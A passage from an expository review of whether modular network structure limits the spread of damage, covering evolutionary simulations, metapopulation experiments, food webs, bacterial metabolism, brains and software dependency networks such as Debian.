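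Distance alone can produce modules too. Gilarranz (2020), in *Generic Emergence of Modularity in Spatial Networks*, placed 100 habitat patches at random on a map and linked any two that were close enough for an animal to travel between them. Areas where patches happened to be dense became modules, separated by the emptier areas between them.

Gilarranz compared these networks with others in which every patch had the same number of links but random partners. The spatial networks were significantly more modular at almost every travel distance. Modularity was highest when animals could travel just far enough to connect all the patches, and it disappeared only when animals could reach nearly every patch from every other. The pattern was the same for mountaintops in the Alps and lakes in Siberia.

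Modules in such a landscape lower fragility if they slow the spread of a disease, but the positions of the mountaintops were not selected for that purpose.

### Selection for evolvability or robustness

The biologists Günter Wagner and Lee Altenberg argued in 1996 that modularity helps organisms adapt because a mutation can improve one function without disrupting others. Suppose a mutation is equally likely to improve or worsen each trait it affects. Then half of the mutations that affect one trait are beneficial, but only one in 1,024 of those that affect ten traits independently improves all ten. Real mutations can be beneficial overall even if they worsen some traits, but affecting fewer traits is still an advantage.

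However, this advantage comes mostly in the future. A modular animal gets no extra food today from its descendants' ability to adapt faster to a different climate. Selection for evolvability is at best indirect, and Clune and colleagues doubt that it is strong enough to explain the modularity found in nature. It also can't start until some modules exist. Clune and colleagues suggest that connection costs could produce the first modules, which selection for evolvability could then strengthen.

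Robustness could give an immediate advantage, since an individual that survives damage can reproduce. *Modularity and anti-modularity in networks with arbitrary degree distribution* presents the usual argument that isolating components limits the effects of a harmful mutation. In *Evolution of Complex Modular Biological Networks*, Hintze and Adami (2008) evolved artificial metabolic networks that became tolerant of faults as they adapted to their environments, but modularity and fault tolerance can evolve together without either causing the other.

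A more direct test is to vary the disturbances and see whether modularity changes. *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity in gene regulatory networks* describes simulated networks of genes that switch one another on and off. For the first 2,000 generations, selection favoured networks that produced a particular pattern of activity, and for the next 8,000 it favoured those that produced a second pattern as well. Selecting for both patterns increased modularity, and the increase was greater when the simulation disturbed the networks' starting states more often.

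The proposed explanation is that some links between modules do harm only in certain states. A network that always starts in the same state may never reach those states, so selection cannot remove the links. Disturbances can push the network into them, which lets selection act against the links. This result is some of the clearest support from simulated evolution for the claim that modules arise because they lower fragility, but the support is limited. Disturbances strengthened a tendency towards modularity that came from the need to produce two patterns, and having fewer links had much the same effect.

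Other simulations have selected for stability directly, and whether modules appeared depended on the model. *Spontaneous Emergence of Modularity in a Model of Evolving Individuals* cites work in which such selection produced modular networks, but in Pan and Sinha's simulations it produced only a chain.

The effects of saving energy and of robustness may also be hard to separate, because backup components and the mechanisms that detect and repair errors all take energy to build and maintain. In *Decoding the Architecture of Living Systems*, De Domenico (2025) argues that the balance between these energy demands favours sparse networks with nested modules. On this view, organisms evolved modules because they provide robustness without using too much energy, so evidence that penalising connections produces modules would not rule out robustness as part of the reason.

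### From small networks to organisms

The retina networks have at most 23 components, including inputs and outputs, and perform one task that researchers chose because it divides neatly in two. Yeast has almost 6,000 genes and about 170,000 pairwise interactions between them, and its genes affect many functions at once. If few of an organism's problems divide as neatly, saving links might produce weaker modules, or modules that match no particular function. The results with the undivided pixel task give some support to this.

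Size also affects what mutations can do. In the retina experiments, mutations could change each link separately. A human brain has about 100 trillion connections, and De Domenico estimates that a simple list of them would take about two million times as much information as human DNA can store, so genes must mostly specify rules for growing connections. In this respect, Dehghani's reservoirs are closer to a brain than the retina networks. But real growth rules can do much more than set the average number of links. For example, they can guide nerve fibres towards particular kinds of cell. The lack of modules in the reservoirs therefore doesn't imply that brains can't evolve them.

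The evidence for connection costs also varies between organisms and organs. It is strongest for nervous systems and blood vessels, where several studies have found layouts that keep connections short. Clune and colleagues describe possible costs in gene and protein networks, such as the limited space on a protein for other molecules to bind, but they call for further work on whether these matter. A conclusion about brains may therefore not apply to the networks inside a cell.

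Comparisons between organisms can help identify why their modules arose, because the explanations make different predictions. If changing goals matter most, organisms in variable environments should be more modular than related ones in stable environments, and one study of bacterial metabolism found this pattern. If connection costs matter most, modularity should be highest where those costs are highest, even in a stable environment. If robustness matters most, organisms that are often damaged should be more modular than organisms that have the same connection costs but are rarely damaged.

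## Controlled experiments with living populations

Ecologists have suggested since the 1970s that modules keep damage from spreading, but Sales-Pardo (2017), in a commentary in *Science*, wrote that experimental evidence had been lacking until that year. Most experiments so far have used metapopulations, which are groups of populations of one species that live in separate places and exchange individuals. The places are the network's components and the routes between them are its links, so a researcher can change the network by opening or closing routes.

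### Springtails in linked habitats

The first test used springtails, tiny wingless animals that live in soil. In *Effects of network modularity on the spread of perturbation impact*, Gilarranz and colleagues (2017) let the springtails move between linked habitats, then removed the population of one habitat and measured how the loss affected the others. In highly modular networks, the effect stayed inside the module where it began.

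Distance alone doesn't explain this. Habitats in the same module are usually fewer steps apart, but *Networks on the workbench* (Gilarranz, Rayfield and colleagues, 2014), an earlier account of the experiment, compared habitats the same number of steps from the damaged one. Those in the damaged module had fewer springtails than those outside it.

The number of routes from the damaged habitat could explain the difference. Suppose the damaged habitat has three neighbours in its module. All three also link to habitat A in the same module, but only one links to habitat B in the next module. A and B are both two steps from the damaged habitat, but three of A's neighbours send it fewer migrants, compared with only one of B's.

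In a mathematical model of the experiment, Gilarranz and colleagues also found that more modular networks held fewer animals when nothing disturbed them. With even a small local disturbance, the protection from modularity outweighed this drawback. In the 2014 account, the number of animals showed no trend with modularity among networks of the same size. The evidence for the drawback therefore comes mainly from the model, and the effect may be too small to notice in a laboratory.

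### Seaweed and seagrass

*Modularity buffers the spread of spatial perturbations in macroalgal networks* (Mintrone, Rindi and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of modularity on natural rocky shores, where large seaweeds form a canopy. When the canopy disappears, a low mat of algae called turf can take over. The researchers marked out three networks, each with three modules of plots, and thinned the canopy along corridors between the plots. They then cleared four plots in one module of each network and let turf grow there. The turf spread mainly to untouched plots in the same module.

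The following details come from FMRead's unsigned summary of the paper. The experiment took place on the Italian island of Capraia, and each module had five plots, each 30 cm square. Turf covered about 30% of the cleared plots after one year and about 70% later. Over the five years of sampling, corridors from cleared plots had much more turf than corridors between uncleared ones. This suggests that the turf spread along the corridors and did not only settle from the water.

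If these details are right, each damaged module had only one untouched plot, for a total of three in the experiment. Those three plots were also close to the clearings, so the field results alone can't fully separate the effect of modules from the effect of distance. According to the summary, the protection did not grow significantly with distance, contrary to theory, and the researchers attributed this to waves and other disturbances at the edges of the networks.

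All three networks on the shore were modular, so the comparison with random networks comes from a computer model that Mintrone and colleagues built to resemble the experiment. In the model, turf spread less in modular networks. According to FMRead's summary, turf affected 30–60% more area in the random ones. The model makes distance a less likely explanation, but it cannot replace a field comparison.

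A related experiment in a seagrass meadow near Livorno did include random networks. Proserpio's master's thesis (2022), *Effetti della modularita sulla propagazione delle perturbazioni nella prateria di Posidonia oceanica*, describes three modular and three random networks, each with ten plots and 14 links. The researchers removed the seagrass leaves from three plots per network, waited six months for turf to settle, and then thinned the leaves along the links by 75%. By August 2021, turf had spread less to the untouched plots in the modular networks than to those in the random ones. Turf declined similarly with distance in both kinds of network, although the researchers had hypothesized a steeper decline in the modular ones.

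The three cleared plots were all in one module in the modular networks but in random positions in the others, so some of the benefit may come from concentrating the damage. Plots had 2.8 links on average, so three cleared plots had about 8.4 link ends. If none of the three were neighbours, about eight links led to untouched plots. If all three were linked to one another, six of those ends joined cleared plots to each other, and only about two links led out. Clearing three linked plots in both kinds of network would be a fairer test of the modules themselves. Spreading the clearings across several modules would show how much protection remains when damage starts in more than one place.

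Even in the modular networks, turf could cross between modules. *Understanding resilience and stability in complex ecological networks*, Mintrone's doctoral thesis, covers both experiments and describes modularity as slowing the spread to other modules. The delay prevents lasting damage only if the canopy recovers in the meantime, and the rise in turf cover from 30% to 70% on the cleared rocky plots suggests it was not recovering there.

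### Slow movement and populations out of step

In 1958, the ecologist Carl Huffaker tested the effect of slow movement by placing plant-eating mites and their mite predators on oranges. In simple arrangements, the predators ate nearly all the prey and then starved. Huffaker then added barriers of petroleum jelly, which slowed mites on foot, and small posts from which the prey could drift to other oranges on silk threads. With these additions, both populations rose and fell three times before the predators died out.

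The prey could reach new oranges before the predators found them, so their relative speeds probably mattered most. Barriers that slowed both species equally might have helped less. Huffaker's system eventually collapsed, so slow movement only postponed extinction.

Slow movement can also help a single species by keeping its populations from rising and falling together. Dey and Joshi (2007, *Local Perturbations Do Not Affect Stability of Laboratory Fruitfly Metapopulations*) cite earlier evidence, including their own 2006 experiment, that low migration reduces fluctuations in the total number of flies and high migration increases them.

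Fruit flies in a small vial tend to overshoot their food supply. A crowded generation lays too many eggs, so few offspring survive, and those few then have plenty of food for a large next generation. To simplify, suppose 100 flies always produce 20 and 20 always produce 100. If one vial has 100 flies when its neighbour has 20, the total is 120 in every generation. If both have 100, the total swings between 200 and 40.

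One vial holds 100 flies and another holds 20. The table shows what happens when a share of the flies in each vial moves to the other.

| Share that move | First vial | Second vial |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92 | 28 |
| 30% | 76 | 44 |
| 50% | 60 | 60 |

At a migration rate of 10%, one vial remains crowded and the other sparse, so their populations continue to alternate. At 50%, the vials become identical, and their populations then rise and crash together. *Stabilizing Spatially-Structured Populations through Adaptive Limiter Control* reports that two linked populations switch from alternating to moving together at a migration rate of about 20%.

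The same paper shows that protecting each population separately can make the combined population less stable. Adaptive limiter control, which adds individuals to a population after a sharp fall, made the combined population steadier at migration rates above 20%. Below 20%, it made the combined population fluctuate more because it disrupted the pattern in which a boom in one place offset a crash in the other. Someone who monitored only the separate populations could miss this harm.

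In a 2007 experiment, Dey and Joshi tested how far a local change spreads when migration is high. They kept flies in eight rings of nine vials for 21 generations and moved 30% of the flies to neighbouring vials each generation. In four of the rings, they also added eight females to the same vial each generation. That vial fluctuated less than the others in its ring. But the average fluctuation of that vial and its two neighbours was no smaller than that of other groups of three, and the rings with added flies were no steadier than those without.

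The fly populations in the vials of these rings tended to rise and fall together, so migration was strong enough to synchronize them even though it did not spread the benefit of the extra flies. This is a reason not to assume that every local change will spread along every link. But adding flies is a mild and helpful disturbance, and four rings of each kind could easily be too few to detect a small effect.

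### When too little movement prevents rescue

Isolation keeps migration from making populations crash together, but it also prevents survivors from recolonizing populations that die out. In the four rings without added flies, Dey and Joshi counted 69 cases in which a vial had no flies left to breed, even after migration. With nine vials per ring over 21 generations, that is about 9% of 756 possible cases.

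If empty vials had stayed empty, then at that rate only about one of a ring's nine vials would still contain flies after 21 generations, on average. After 50 generations, there would be a 93% chance that none did. In the experiment, flies from neighbouring vials recolonised the empty ones. This is the rescue regime Zelnik and colleagues found in their model.

A moderate rate of migration can re-establish extinct populations without synchronising population sizes across vials. A few flies, or a single mated female, may be enough to restart an empty vial, but a large share of both populations must migrate to even out their sizes. At a migration rate of 10%, five flies leave a vial of 50, which is enough to found a new population but changes a crowded neighbour very little.

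Field experiments have also found harm from isolation, although its cause is harder to identify. Bertellotti, Sommer and colleagues (2023), in *Impacts of habitat connectivity on grassland arthropod metacommunity structure*, mowed a grassland in Connecticut to leave patches of tall vegetation with different numbers of corridors between them, using four plots of each kind. In the second year, partly connected patches yielded twice as many ground-dwelling insects, spiders and similar animals as isolated ones, and unmowed plots yielded 2.5 times as many. Flying insects showed no effect, presumably because they could cross the mown strips.

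Bertellotti and colleagues acknowledge that the less connected plots were also mowed more, which could have reduced the animals' numbers by itself. They caught ground animals in traps sunk into the soil, and the size of the catch depends on how much the animals move as well as how many there are. Springtails, the animals in the first modularity experiment, did not respond to the connections, so the best number of corridors probably differs between species in the same landscape.

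### When movement is uneven

The balance also depends on which way individuals move. Limdi, Pérez-Escudero and colleagues (2018), in *Asymmetric migration decreases stability but increases resilience in a heterogeneous metapopulation*, grew yeast in star-shaped networks with one central population and nine side populations. Every day they diluted each population in fresh medium, then moved 60% of its remaining cells. Cells from the centre went in equal shares to the side populations, and cells from the side populations went to the centre.

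If all ten populations start the same size, each side population keeps 40% of its cells and receives 6.7% of the centre's, which leaves it at 47% of its original size. The centre reaches 5.8 times its original size. The cells then grow until the next day.

Some of the yeast cells make an enzyme that breaks sugar into a form all the cells can use. When there are too few of these cells, the population doesn't get enough sugar and collapses. The researchers compared the survival of the stars with that of sets of ten isolated populations under two kinds of stress.

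| Disturbance | Isolated populations that survived | Star networks that survived |
|---|---|---|
| Constant dilution by a factor of 1,300 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 3 |
| High salt for one day | 1 of 5 | 3 of 3 |

Under constant dilution, the side populations collapsed first. They sent most of their cells to the centre, which left them as sparse as if the researchers had diluted them by a factor of about 2,800. The centre then kept losing migrants but received none, so it died out too.

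After the salt shock, the centre survived because it had more cells and a larger share of enzyme-makers than an isolated population. Cells from the centre then repopulated the sides. Whether these links made a network more or less fragile therefore depended on the disturbance.

With numbers this small, there would be a 7% chance that the four survivors included all three stars even if links made no difference to recovery from salt. But the researchers repeated the experiment, and yeast populations made up entirely of enzyme-makers showed the same pattern. In their model, networks in which every population exchanged equal numbers with every other behaved like isolated populations, as long as all the populations started the same. The cause was therefore the uneven flow rather than the links themselves.

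### From habitats to other networks

The experiments on modules all used networks of places, where a link carries individuals from one habitat to another. In a food web, a link usually means that one species eats another, so the loss of a predator may increase the number of its prey. In Thébault and Fontaine's simulations of pollination networks, separating species into modules reduced the number that survived, so the springtail results should not be assumed to apply to every kind of biological network. A closer test would rearrange which species in a community interact, keeping the number and strength of the links the same, and then remove one species, but this is much harder than closing a passage between two habitats.

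The experiments also tested modules only against damage that started within one module. A heatwave or drought can hit every module at once, and boundaries between modules don't prevent the initial damage. The yeast experiment included a shock to every population at once, but recovery depended on one unusually strong population that could restock the others. A design with many small, equal modules would lack such a population.

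These experiments also cannot show why modules arise, because the researchers chose the networks. Gilarranz found that in nature the layout of habitats can be enough to produce modules. An experiment on how modules originate would have to let the links evolve. For example, researchers could keep microbes whose tendency to migrate is heritable, damage some metapopulations often and others rarely, and test after many generations whether the frequently damaged ones had evolved fewer or slower exchanges between groups.

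## Observed structure of cells, brains and food webs

The networks in cells, brains and food webs arose naturally, whereas researchers chose those in the experiments on living populations. Measuring natural networks can therefore show how common modules are and where they occur, but it is much harder to tell from such measurements what the modules do or why they exist.

### Choosing a baseline

Random networks can have a high modularity score (Q) by chance, so researchers often compare a real network with shuffled copies of it. To make a copy, a computer picks two links, A–B and C–D, replaces them with A–D and C–B, and repeats this many times. Every component keeps its number of links, but any groups mostly disappear. Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2007), in *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks*, used shuffled copies to put networks of different sizes on one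 scale:

Qₘ = (Q − Q_rand)/(Q_max − Q_rand)

Q_rand is the average score of the copies, and Q_max is an estimate of the highest possible score, 1 − 1/M for a network with M modules. For a network with ten modules, Q_max is 0.9. If its raw score Q is 0.8, Qₘ is 0.5 when the copies average 0.7, but only 0.17 when they average 0.78.

A high score on this scale shows only that the links aren't random. Shuffling the links can give species impossible diets, so almost any realistic set of diets could look modular by comparison. Guimerà, Stouffer and colleagues (2010), in *Origin of compartmentalization in food webs*, therefore compared ten real webs with a more demanding baseline, the niche model. In this model, each species has a position on a line, which may roughly correspond to body size, and each predator eats all the species within one stretch of the line. In a generalized version, some of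 a predator's prey lie outside that stretch. The model doesn't include habitats, families of related species or any other groups.

Groups appeared anyway, because species close together on the line tend to have the same predators and prey. Guimerà and colleagues measured modularity in three ways: by the links inside groups, by shared prey and by shared predators. In 28 of the 30 comparisons, the real web's modularity was within the range that the generalized model produced 99% of the time. In the other two, it was slightly below that range.

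This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the scatter of diets in each model web was chosen partly to match the real web's modularity. But the original niche model, which has no such adjustment, tended to produce webs even more modular than the real ones. Under either model, the ten food webs had no extra modularity that would need another explanation, such as selection for stability.

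### Whether compartments protect food webs

Ecologists call the modules in a food web compartments. Compartments could limit damage even if they result from diets. Stouffer and Bascompte (2011), in *Compartmentalization increases food-web persistence*, concluded from simulations that compartments keep extinctions from spreading and allow more species to survive in the long run. The benefit was greater in more complex webs, which might help explain how large communities survive despite May's criterion.

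Mougi (2018), in *Spatial compartmentation and food web stability*, modelled food webs whose compartments were separate places linked by migration, rather than groups of species. In this model, compartments helped stability less than ecologists had thought, and they made larger systems much less stable.

There is little evidence from real food webs that compartments keep disturbances from spreading. *Identifying compartments in ecological networks based on energy channels* says this idea "has not been tested well". It describes an influential earlier analysis in which Krause and colleagues removed only two groups of organisms from a food web, assumed that predators would eat more of their remaining prey, and did not calculate how any population would change.

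Recent estimates of Q for large food webs also depend heavily on models. In *Algorithmic reconstruction of trophic networks from open-access species lists reveals key organisms*, Brun-Usan, Latorre and colleagues (2026) obtained values between 0.1 and 0.5 for about 160 wetlands. These values are predictions rather than observations, because the study took lists of the species in each wetland and predicted who eats whom from body size, diet and habitat. In a test on five well-studied food webs, the method typically predicted over 80% of the recorded links, compared with about 20% for random networks. However, the method is based on a version of the niche model, which produces compartments by itself.

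Kajihara and Hynson (2024), in *Networks as tools for defining emergent properties of microbiomes and their stability*, found that nearly all the microbiome studies they reviewed treat high modularity as a sign of a stable community. Some of these studies use modularity to measure stability, so they cannot test whether modules make a community stable.

### Modules that damage leaves behind

High modularity can result from damage. For example, a network might consist of two groups of three species, with links between all the members of each group, and a generalist linked to all six. It has 12 of 21 possible links, so its connectance is 0.57, and its highest Q is 0.22. If the generalist dies out, only the two separate groups remain, connectance falls to 0.40 and Q rises to 0.50.

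Something similar may have happened in Canadian lakes. In *Temporal dynamics of ecological networks*, Pham, Taranu and colleagues (2025) compared water flea remains in the top layer of mud from 101 lakes with those in a layer from before 1850. They grouped the lakes by how much farming, building and mining surrounds them today. For each group and period, they built one network, linking two kinds of water flea if their relative abundances rose and fell together from lake to lake. In the table, the first figure in each pair is from before 1850 and the second is modern.

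| Human impact today | Kinds of water flea | Links | Connectance | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (43 lakes) | 43, 44 | 73, 74 | 0.081, 0.078 | 0.47, 0.41 |
| Moderate (39 lakes) | 41, 35 | 50, 37 | 0.061, 0.062 | 0.65, 0.72 |
| High (19 lakes) | 38, 27 | 60, 27 | 0.085, 0.077 | 0.55, 0.78 |

In the lakes with the most human impact, modularity rose sharply and connectance, the share of possible links that are present, fell slightly. These lakes lost 55% of their links, but the number of possible links also fell by half because there were fewer kinds of water flea. The largest group shrank from 12 kinds to five, and the kinds that disappeared had at least five links each. Pham and colleagues suggest that modularity rose because the lakes lost generalists and their links.

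Pham and colleagues also generated random networks with the same numbers of water fleas and the same connectance as the real ones. Modularity rose significantly in these too, which they present as support for their finding. But the random networks include no ecological processes, so if they show the same rise, having fewer species and links is enough to produce it, and there is no need to suppose that the survivors reorganized into protective groups.

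Modularity can also rise without species loss. In complete mud cores from two other lakes, Q was higher after about 1920 than before. In Lac Michaud, the number of kinds barely changed, from 18 to 19, but links fell from 25 to 15 and Q rose from 0.40 to 0.76. In Lac de Saint-Damase, both kinds and links increased, but connectance fell and Q rose from 0.61 to 0.75, although that rise was not quite significant in the comparison with random networks.

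These networks are weak evidence about the food web of any particular lake. Two kinds of water flea may rise and fall together because both do well in clear water, and pollution could remove the link between them without changing how they affect each other. Each class and period also has only one network. Before 1850, the three classes already ranged from 0.47 to 0.65, so a rise of 0.23 is not much larger than the differences between classes before most of the damage.

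Even so, the study shows why we can't safely infer cause from a high Q in a survey. If disturbed communities are more modular, modules may have protected the species that remain, or disturbance may have removed whatever joined the modules together. Pham and colleagues are unsure whether the lakes became more fragile. They suggest that lower connectance makes a community more vulnerable to further extinctions and that higher modularity might compensate, but in Grilli and colleagues' models modularity helps only under particular conditions.

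### Bacteria in changing environments

An explanation of how modules evolve should predict which species have more of them, so comparing many species is one way to test it. In simulations, modules evolve when goals change but keep the same subgoals. Parter and colleagues tested whether bacteria follow this pattern. They built networks of the chemical reactions in 117 species, linking compounds that take part in the same reaction. They also ranked the species' habitats from most constant, for bacteria that can live only with a host, to most variable, for bacteria in soil.

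Bacteria in more variable habitats had more modular networks, with a correlation of 0.63, but their networks were also larger. When Parter and colleagues reduced every network to 60 compounds, the correlation was still 0.59. When they instead adjusted for size statistically, it fell to 0.24, which means habitat variability would explain only about 6% of the variation in modularity not explained by network size.

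A comparison of two related bacteria suggests how a constant habitat could reduce modularity. *E. coli*, which lives both inside and outside animals, has two separate pathways that make the same intermediate from the same starting compound, one for producing histidine and the other for producing purines. When it finds histidine or purines ready-made, it can shut down the pathway it doesn't need. *Buchnera* lives inside aphids and always has to make histidine for them, so it can also use the intermediate from that pathway to make purines. Sharing the pathway requires fewer enzymes, but a single faulty enzyme can then stop production of both. The modular arrangement is less fragile in this case, although Parter and colleagues attribute it to changing needs rather than protection from faults.

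Takemoto (2013), in *Does Habitat Variability Really Promote Metabolic Network Modularity?*, repeated the comparison with 115 of the same species and a newer database of reactions, and the correlation disappeared (−0.03). To check whether the method was responsible, Takemoto ran the same analysis on older data and found a positive correlation of 0.31. The link between habitat and modularity therefore probably came from gaps in the earlier data.

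The updates had increased the average number of compounds per network by 59% and the number of links by 69%. Bacteria that depend on a host gained many entirely new pathways, which can form new modules. In species from variable habitats, more of the new links joined compounds already in the network, which may have blurred the boundaries between modules. Takemoto presents this explanation as speculation, but it fits the data, because modularity fell most where the share of new links between existing compounds was highest.

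Takemoto then looked at 383 bacteria and found lower modularity in those that need oxygen and in those that live at very high temperatures. The differences were small, and most of the bacteria grow at similar moderate temperatures, so oxygen and temperature aren't a strong alternative explanation. Takemoto also notes that six broad habitat classes may not capture how much a bacterium's surroundings vary. The theory of changing goals could still be right, but the bacterial evidence that seemed to confirm it no longer does.

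Some of the disagreement may come from what researchers count as a module. In *Environmental versatility promotes modularity in genome-scale metabolic networks*, Samal, Wagner and Martin (2011) define a module as a set of reactions whose rates can change only in fixed proportion to one another. They argue that such modules can arise without selection for modularity itself, as a by-product of a network having to support life in several chemical environments. Q might not detect modules defined this way.

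### Genes and metabolism in one network

A cell's genes control which enzymes it makes, and the enzymes carry out its chemical reactions. Some products of those reactions switch genes on or off. The gene and reaction networks therefore depend on each other, like the power grid and its control system in Buldyrev and colleagues' model. In that model, such dependence made failure sudden and complete.

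Klosik, Grimbs and colleagues (2017), in *The interdependent network of gene regulation and metabolism*, tested whether a bacterium is equally fragile. They combined the known genes, proteins and reactions of *E. coli* into a network of 10,383 components and 24,150 one-way links. Then they made some components fail and applied these rules:

- A reaction fails if any of its ingredients is missing.
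- A compound becomes unavailable only if every reaction that makes it has failed.
- A component fails if anything that regulates it fails.

Small disturbances typically spread through the whole system if they began among the genes, but mostly stayed within metabolism if they began there. The researchers also shuffled the links in four ways, each of which preserved every component's numbers of incoming and outgoing links. The real network survived much larger disturbances than any of the shuffled versions, so its tolerance depended on the arrangement of the links as well as their number. A compound in this model can survive the loss of one of the reactions that make it, whereas a component in Buldyrev and colleagues' model fails as soon as its single partner in the other network does. This may explain part of the difference between their results.

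Klosik and colleagues argue that the difference between genes and metabolism is useful because a bacterium's surroundings constantly disturb its metabolism, which should tolerate minor changes, while its genes should respond quickly to important ones. However, many more links run from genes to metabolism than the other way, and most of the shuffled networks showed a slight difference in the same direction. Some of the difference may therefore come from the genes' position near the top of a control hierarchy.

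The third rule also exaggerates the damage from genes. In a real cell, losing a regulator that switches a gene off may leave the gene working, perhaps too much, but the model counts the gene as failed. Klosik and colleagues describe the final set of failures as an estimate of everything a disturbance could affect. The study is good evidence that the starting point matters, but it doesn't measure how often real bacteria die from such faults.

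### Wiring and delay in brains

Brains offer better evidence on why modules exist, because researchers can measure how much space and energy a connection uses. A human brain is about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of the body's energy at rest. Bullmore and Sporns (2012), in *The economy of brain network organization*, argue that brains save space and energy by keeping most connections short, which favours groups of densely linked neighbouring neurons. Brains also have some long connections, which use more space and energy but let distant regions exchange signals in a few steps.

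In *Nonoptimal component placement, but short processing paths, due to long-distance projections in neural systems*, Kaiser and Hilgetag (2006) tested whether brains use as little wiring as possible. Using a computer to rearrange the parts of known brain networks without changing their connections, they reduced the total length of wiring by 32% for the macaque cortex and by 48% for the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*. When they rebuilt the networks using only the shortest possible connections, signals had to pass through more steps. Short wiring therefore doesn't explain the layout by itself, though it might in combination with the need to keep the number of steps low.

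Neither of these pressures involves containing damage, and the long connections could make that harder. The wiring evidence gives no reason to think that brain modules exist because they limit the spread of faults, though they may have that effect.

Delay is another reason to process information locally. Ringo, Doty and colleagues (1994), in *Time is of the essence*, estimated that a signal takes more than 25 milliseconds on average to cross between the two halves of a human brain. A calculation that needs four crossings in each direction would therefore take at least 200 milliseconds. The same exchanges would take 20 milliseconds between neurons a tenth as far apart, if the fibres were equally fast. Ringo and colleagues proposed that urgent tasks therefore tend to be handled within one half of the brain. They also trained simulated networks with two halves, and the networks with longer delays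 depended less on the links between the halves. They called the idea a conjecture, and the simulations show only that delay could have this effect.

A brain could reduce these delays with faster nerve fibres, but these take up a lot of room. In a bare fibre, speed increases roughly with the square root of the diameter, so doubling the speed requires four times the diameter and 16 times the volume. Myelin, a fatty insulation, makes speed roughly proportional to diameter, so doubling the speed of an insulated fibre takes about four times the volume. If every fibre grew this much, the neurons would also be farther apart, which would cancel some of the gain.

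### Slow signals and inhibition

Vertebrates insulate many of their nerve fibres, which speeds conduction, and squid have giant fibres about half a millimetre thick that trigger a fast escape. This suggests that delay in nerves is mostly a physical limitation that animals use resources to reduce where speed matters, rather than a safeguard. Delay could still protect a brain by accident, but it would not stop a signal that grows at every step.

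Neurons that excite one another can produce runaway activity, which inhibitory neurons prevent by suppressing the neurons around them. Suppose that without inhibition, each burst of activity would be 1.5 times as large as the last. If inhibitory neurons immediately subtract 0.7 times the current activity, each burst is only 0.8 times as large as the last, and the activity fades. If they instead subtract 0.7 times the activity from two steps earlier, they overshoot, and the swings grow by about 10% per step. Slow connections can therefore make runaway activity more likely if they delay inhibition.

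Drugs that block inhibition can cause seizures, which is direct evidence that inhibition restrains activity in real brains. In *Feedforward inhibition contributes to the control of epileptiform propagation speed*, Trevelyan, Sussillo and Yuste (2007) recorded seizure-like activity in slices of cortex that they had made prone to it by removing magnesium. When inhibition ahead of the activity was intact, the activity advanced at only about 0.1 millimetres per second. It spread faster as inhibition weakened over successive episodes, and its speed was closely related to the strength of inhibition over a thousandfold range of speeds.

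Even slow nerve fibres carry signals about a thousand times faster than 0.1 millimetres per second, so conduction delay can't explain why the activity advanced so slowly. It advanced slowly because it had to overcome inhibition in each area before moving on to the next. In this case inhibition provided the protection, and a brain with slower fibres but weaker inhibition would not have been safer.

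## Observed structure of software and machines

Software is useful for studying how far a disturbance could spread through a system and whether anyone chose the architecture to stop it. A program's code records most of the links between its parts. Engineers can also explain why they divided a system into modules, whereas researchers who study cells and food webs usually have to infer what the modules are for.

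### Propagation cost

A design structure matrix is a square table with a row and a column for each part of a design. A mark in a cell means that the part in that row depends on the part in that column. For example, if a program has five parts, in which A uses B and C, B uses D, and C uses E, its matrix has four marks.

A change to E may require a change to C, which may require a change to A, so A depends indirectly on E. The table adds these indirect dependencies. Each entry is the number of steps from the part in the row to the part it depends on, with 0 for the part itself.

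| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| B | – | 0 | – | 1 | – |
| C | – | – | 0 | – | 1 |
| D | – | – | – | 0 | – |
| E | – | – | – | – | 0 |

The column for E has three numbers, because a change to E can reach E, C and A, or 60% of the program. The share is also 60% for D, but 40% for B and C and 20% for A. Propagation cost is the average of these shares, 44%, or 11 filled cells out of 25. For a program with thousands of files, a computer can find the indirect dependencies by taking powers of the matrix. The square shows two-step dependencies, the cube shows three-step ones, and so on.

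One extra link can raise propagation cost sharply. If a programmer makes D use A, then A, B and D form a loop, and a change to any of them can reach the other two. A change to C can now reach four parts, and a change to E can reach all five. Propagation cost rises from 44% to 72%.

Propagation cost measures how much of a program a change could reach, but not how readily each dependency passes the change on or how fast it spreads. If each dependency passes on only one change in ten, a change has a 1% chance of crossing two steps. Changes can therefore do very different amounts of damage in two programs with the same propagation cost.

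### Linux and Mozilla

In *Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs*, MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin (2006) used design structure matrices to compare Linux, an open-source operating system, with the Mozilla web browser, which began as a company's proprietary product. They found that Linux was more modular than the first version of Mozilla. Mozilla's developers later redesigned the browser to make it more modular, and the new version was significantly more modular than both the first version and Linux.

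The comparison between the two products is weak evidence about the effects of open-source development, because an operating system and a browser do different jobs. The comparison of Mozilla before and after its redesign is stronger evidence that developers can deliberately change an architecture, since both versions were browsers. But the study measured the code's structure rather than its faults, so it doesn't show whether the redesign made the browser more reliable.

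### The growth of Debian

Debian is a free operating system that comes as thousands of software packages. One package depends on another if it can't work without it. Two packages conflict if a user can't have both installed on the same computer. Fortuna, Bonachela and Levin (2011), in *Evolution of a Modular Software Network*, analyzed ten major releases of Debian, starting in 1996. The last two rows of the table follow from their counts.

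| | First release studied | Tenth release |
|---|---|---|
| Packages | 448 | 28,245 |
| Dependencies | 539 | 101,521 |
| Conflicts | 28 | 4,755 |
| Dependencies per package | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Connectance | 0.27% | 0.013% |

The average package came to depend directly on three times as many others, yet connectance fell by a factor of about 21, because the number of possible links grows with the square of the number of packages. The fall in connectance therefore does not mean that the packages became less interdependent.

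Modularity (Q) was between 0.50 and 0.56 in every Debian release, well above the values for shuffled networks. Fortuna and colleagues report that modularity increased up to the sixth release, but they measured this by how many standard deviations Q was above the average for the shuffled networks. That number rose from 10 to 136 and later settled at about 45. It can rise even if Q stays the same, because chance fluctuations in Q tend to shrink as networks grow, so the rise is doubtful evidence that Debian became more modular.

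They then tested whether the modules helped users install more software. A computer picked packages at random and installed each one together with everything it needed, directly or indirectly. If a package or anything it needed conflicted with installed software, the computer rejected that package and any that depended on it. It continued until no more packages could be installed.

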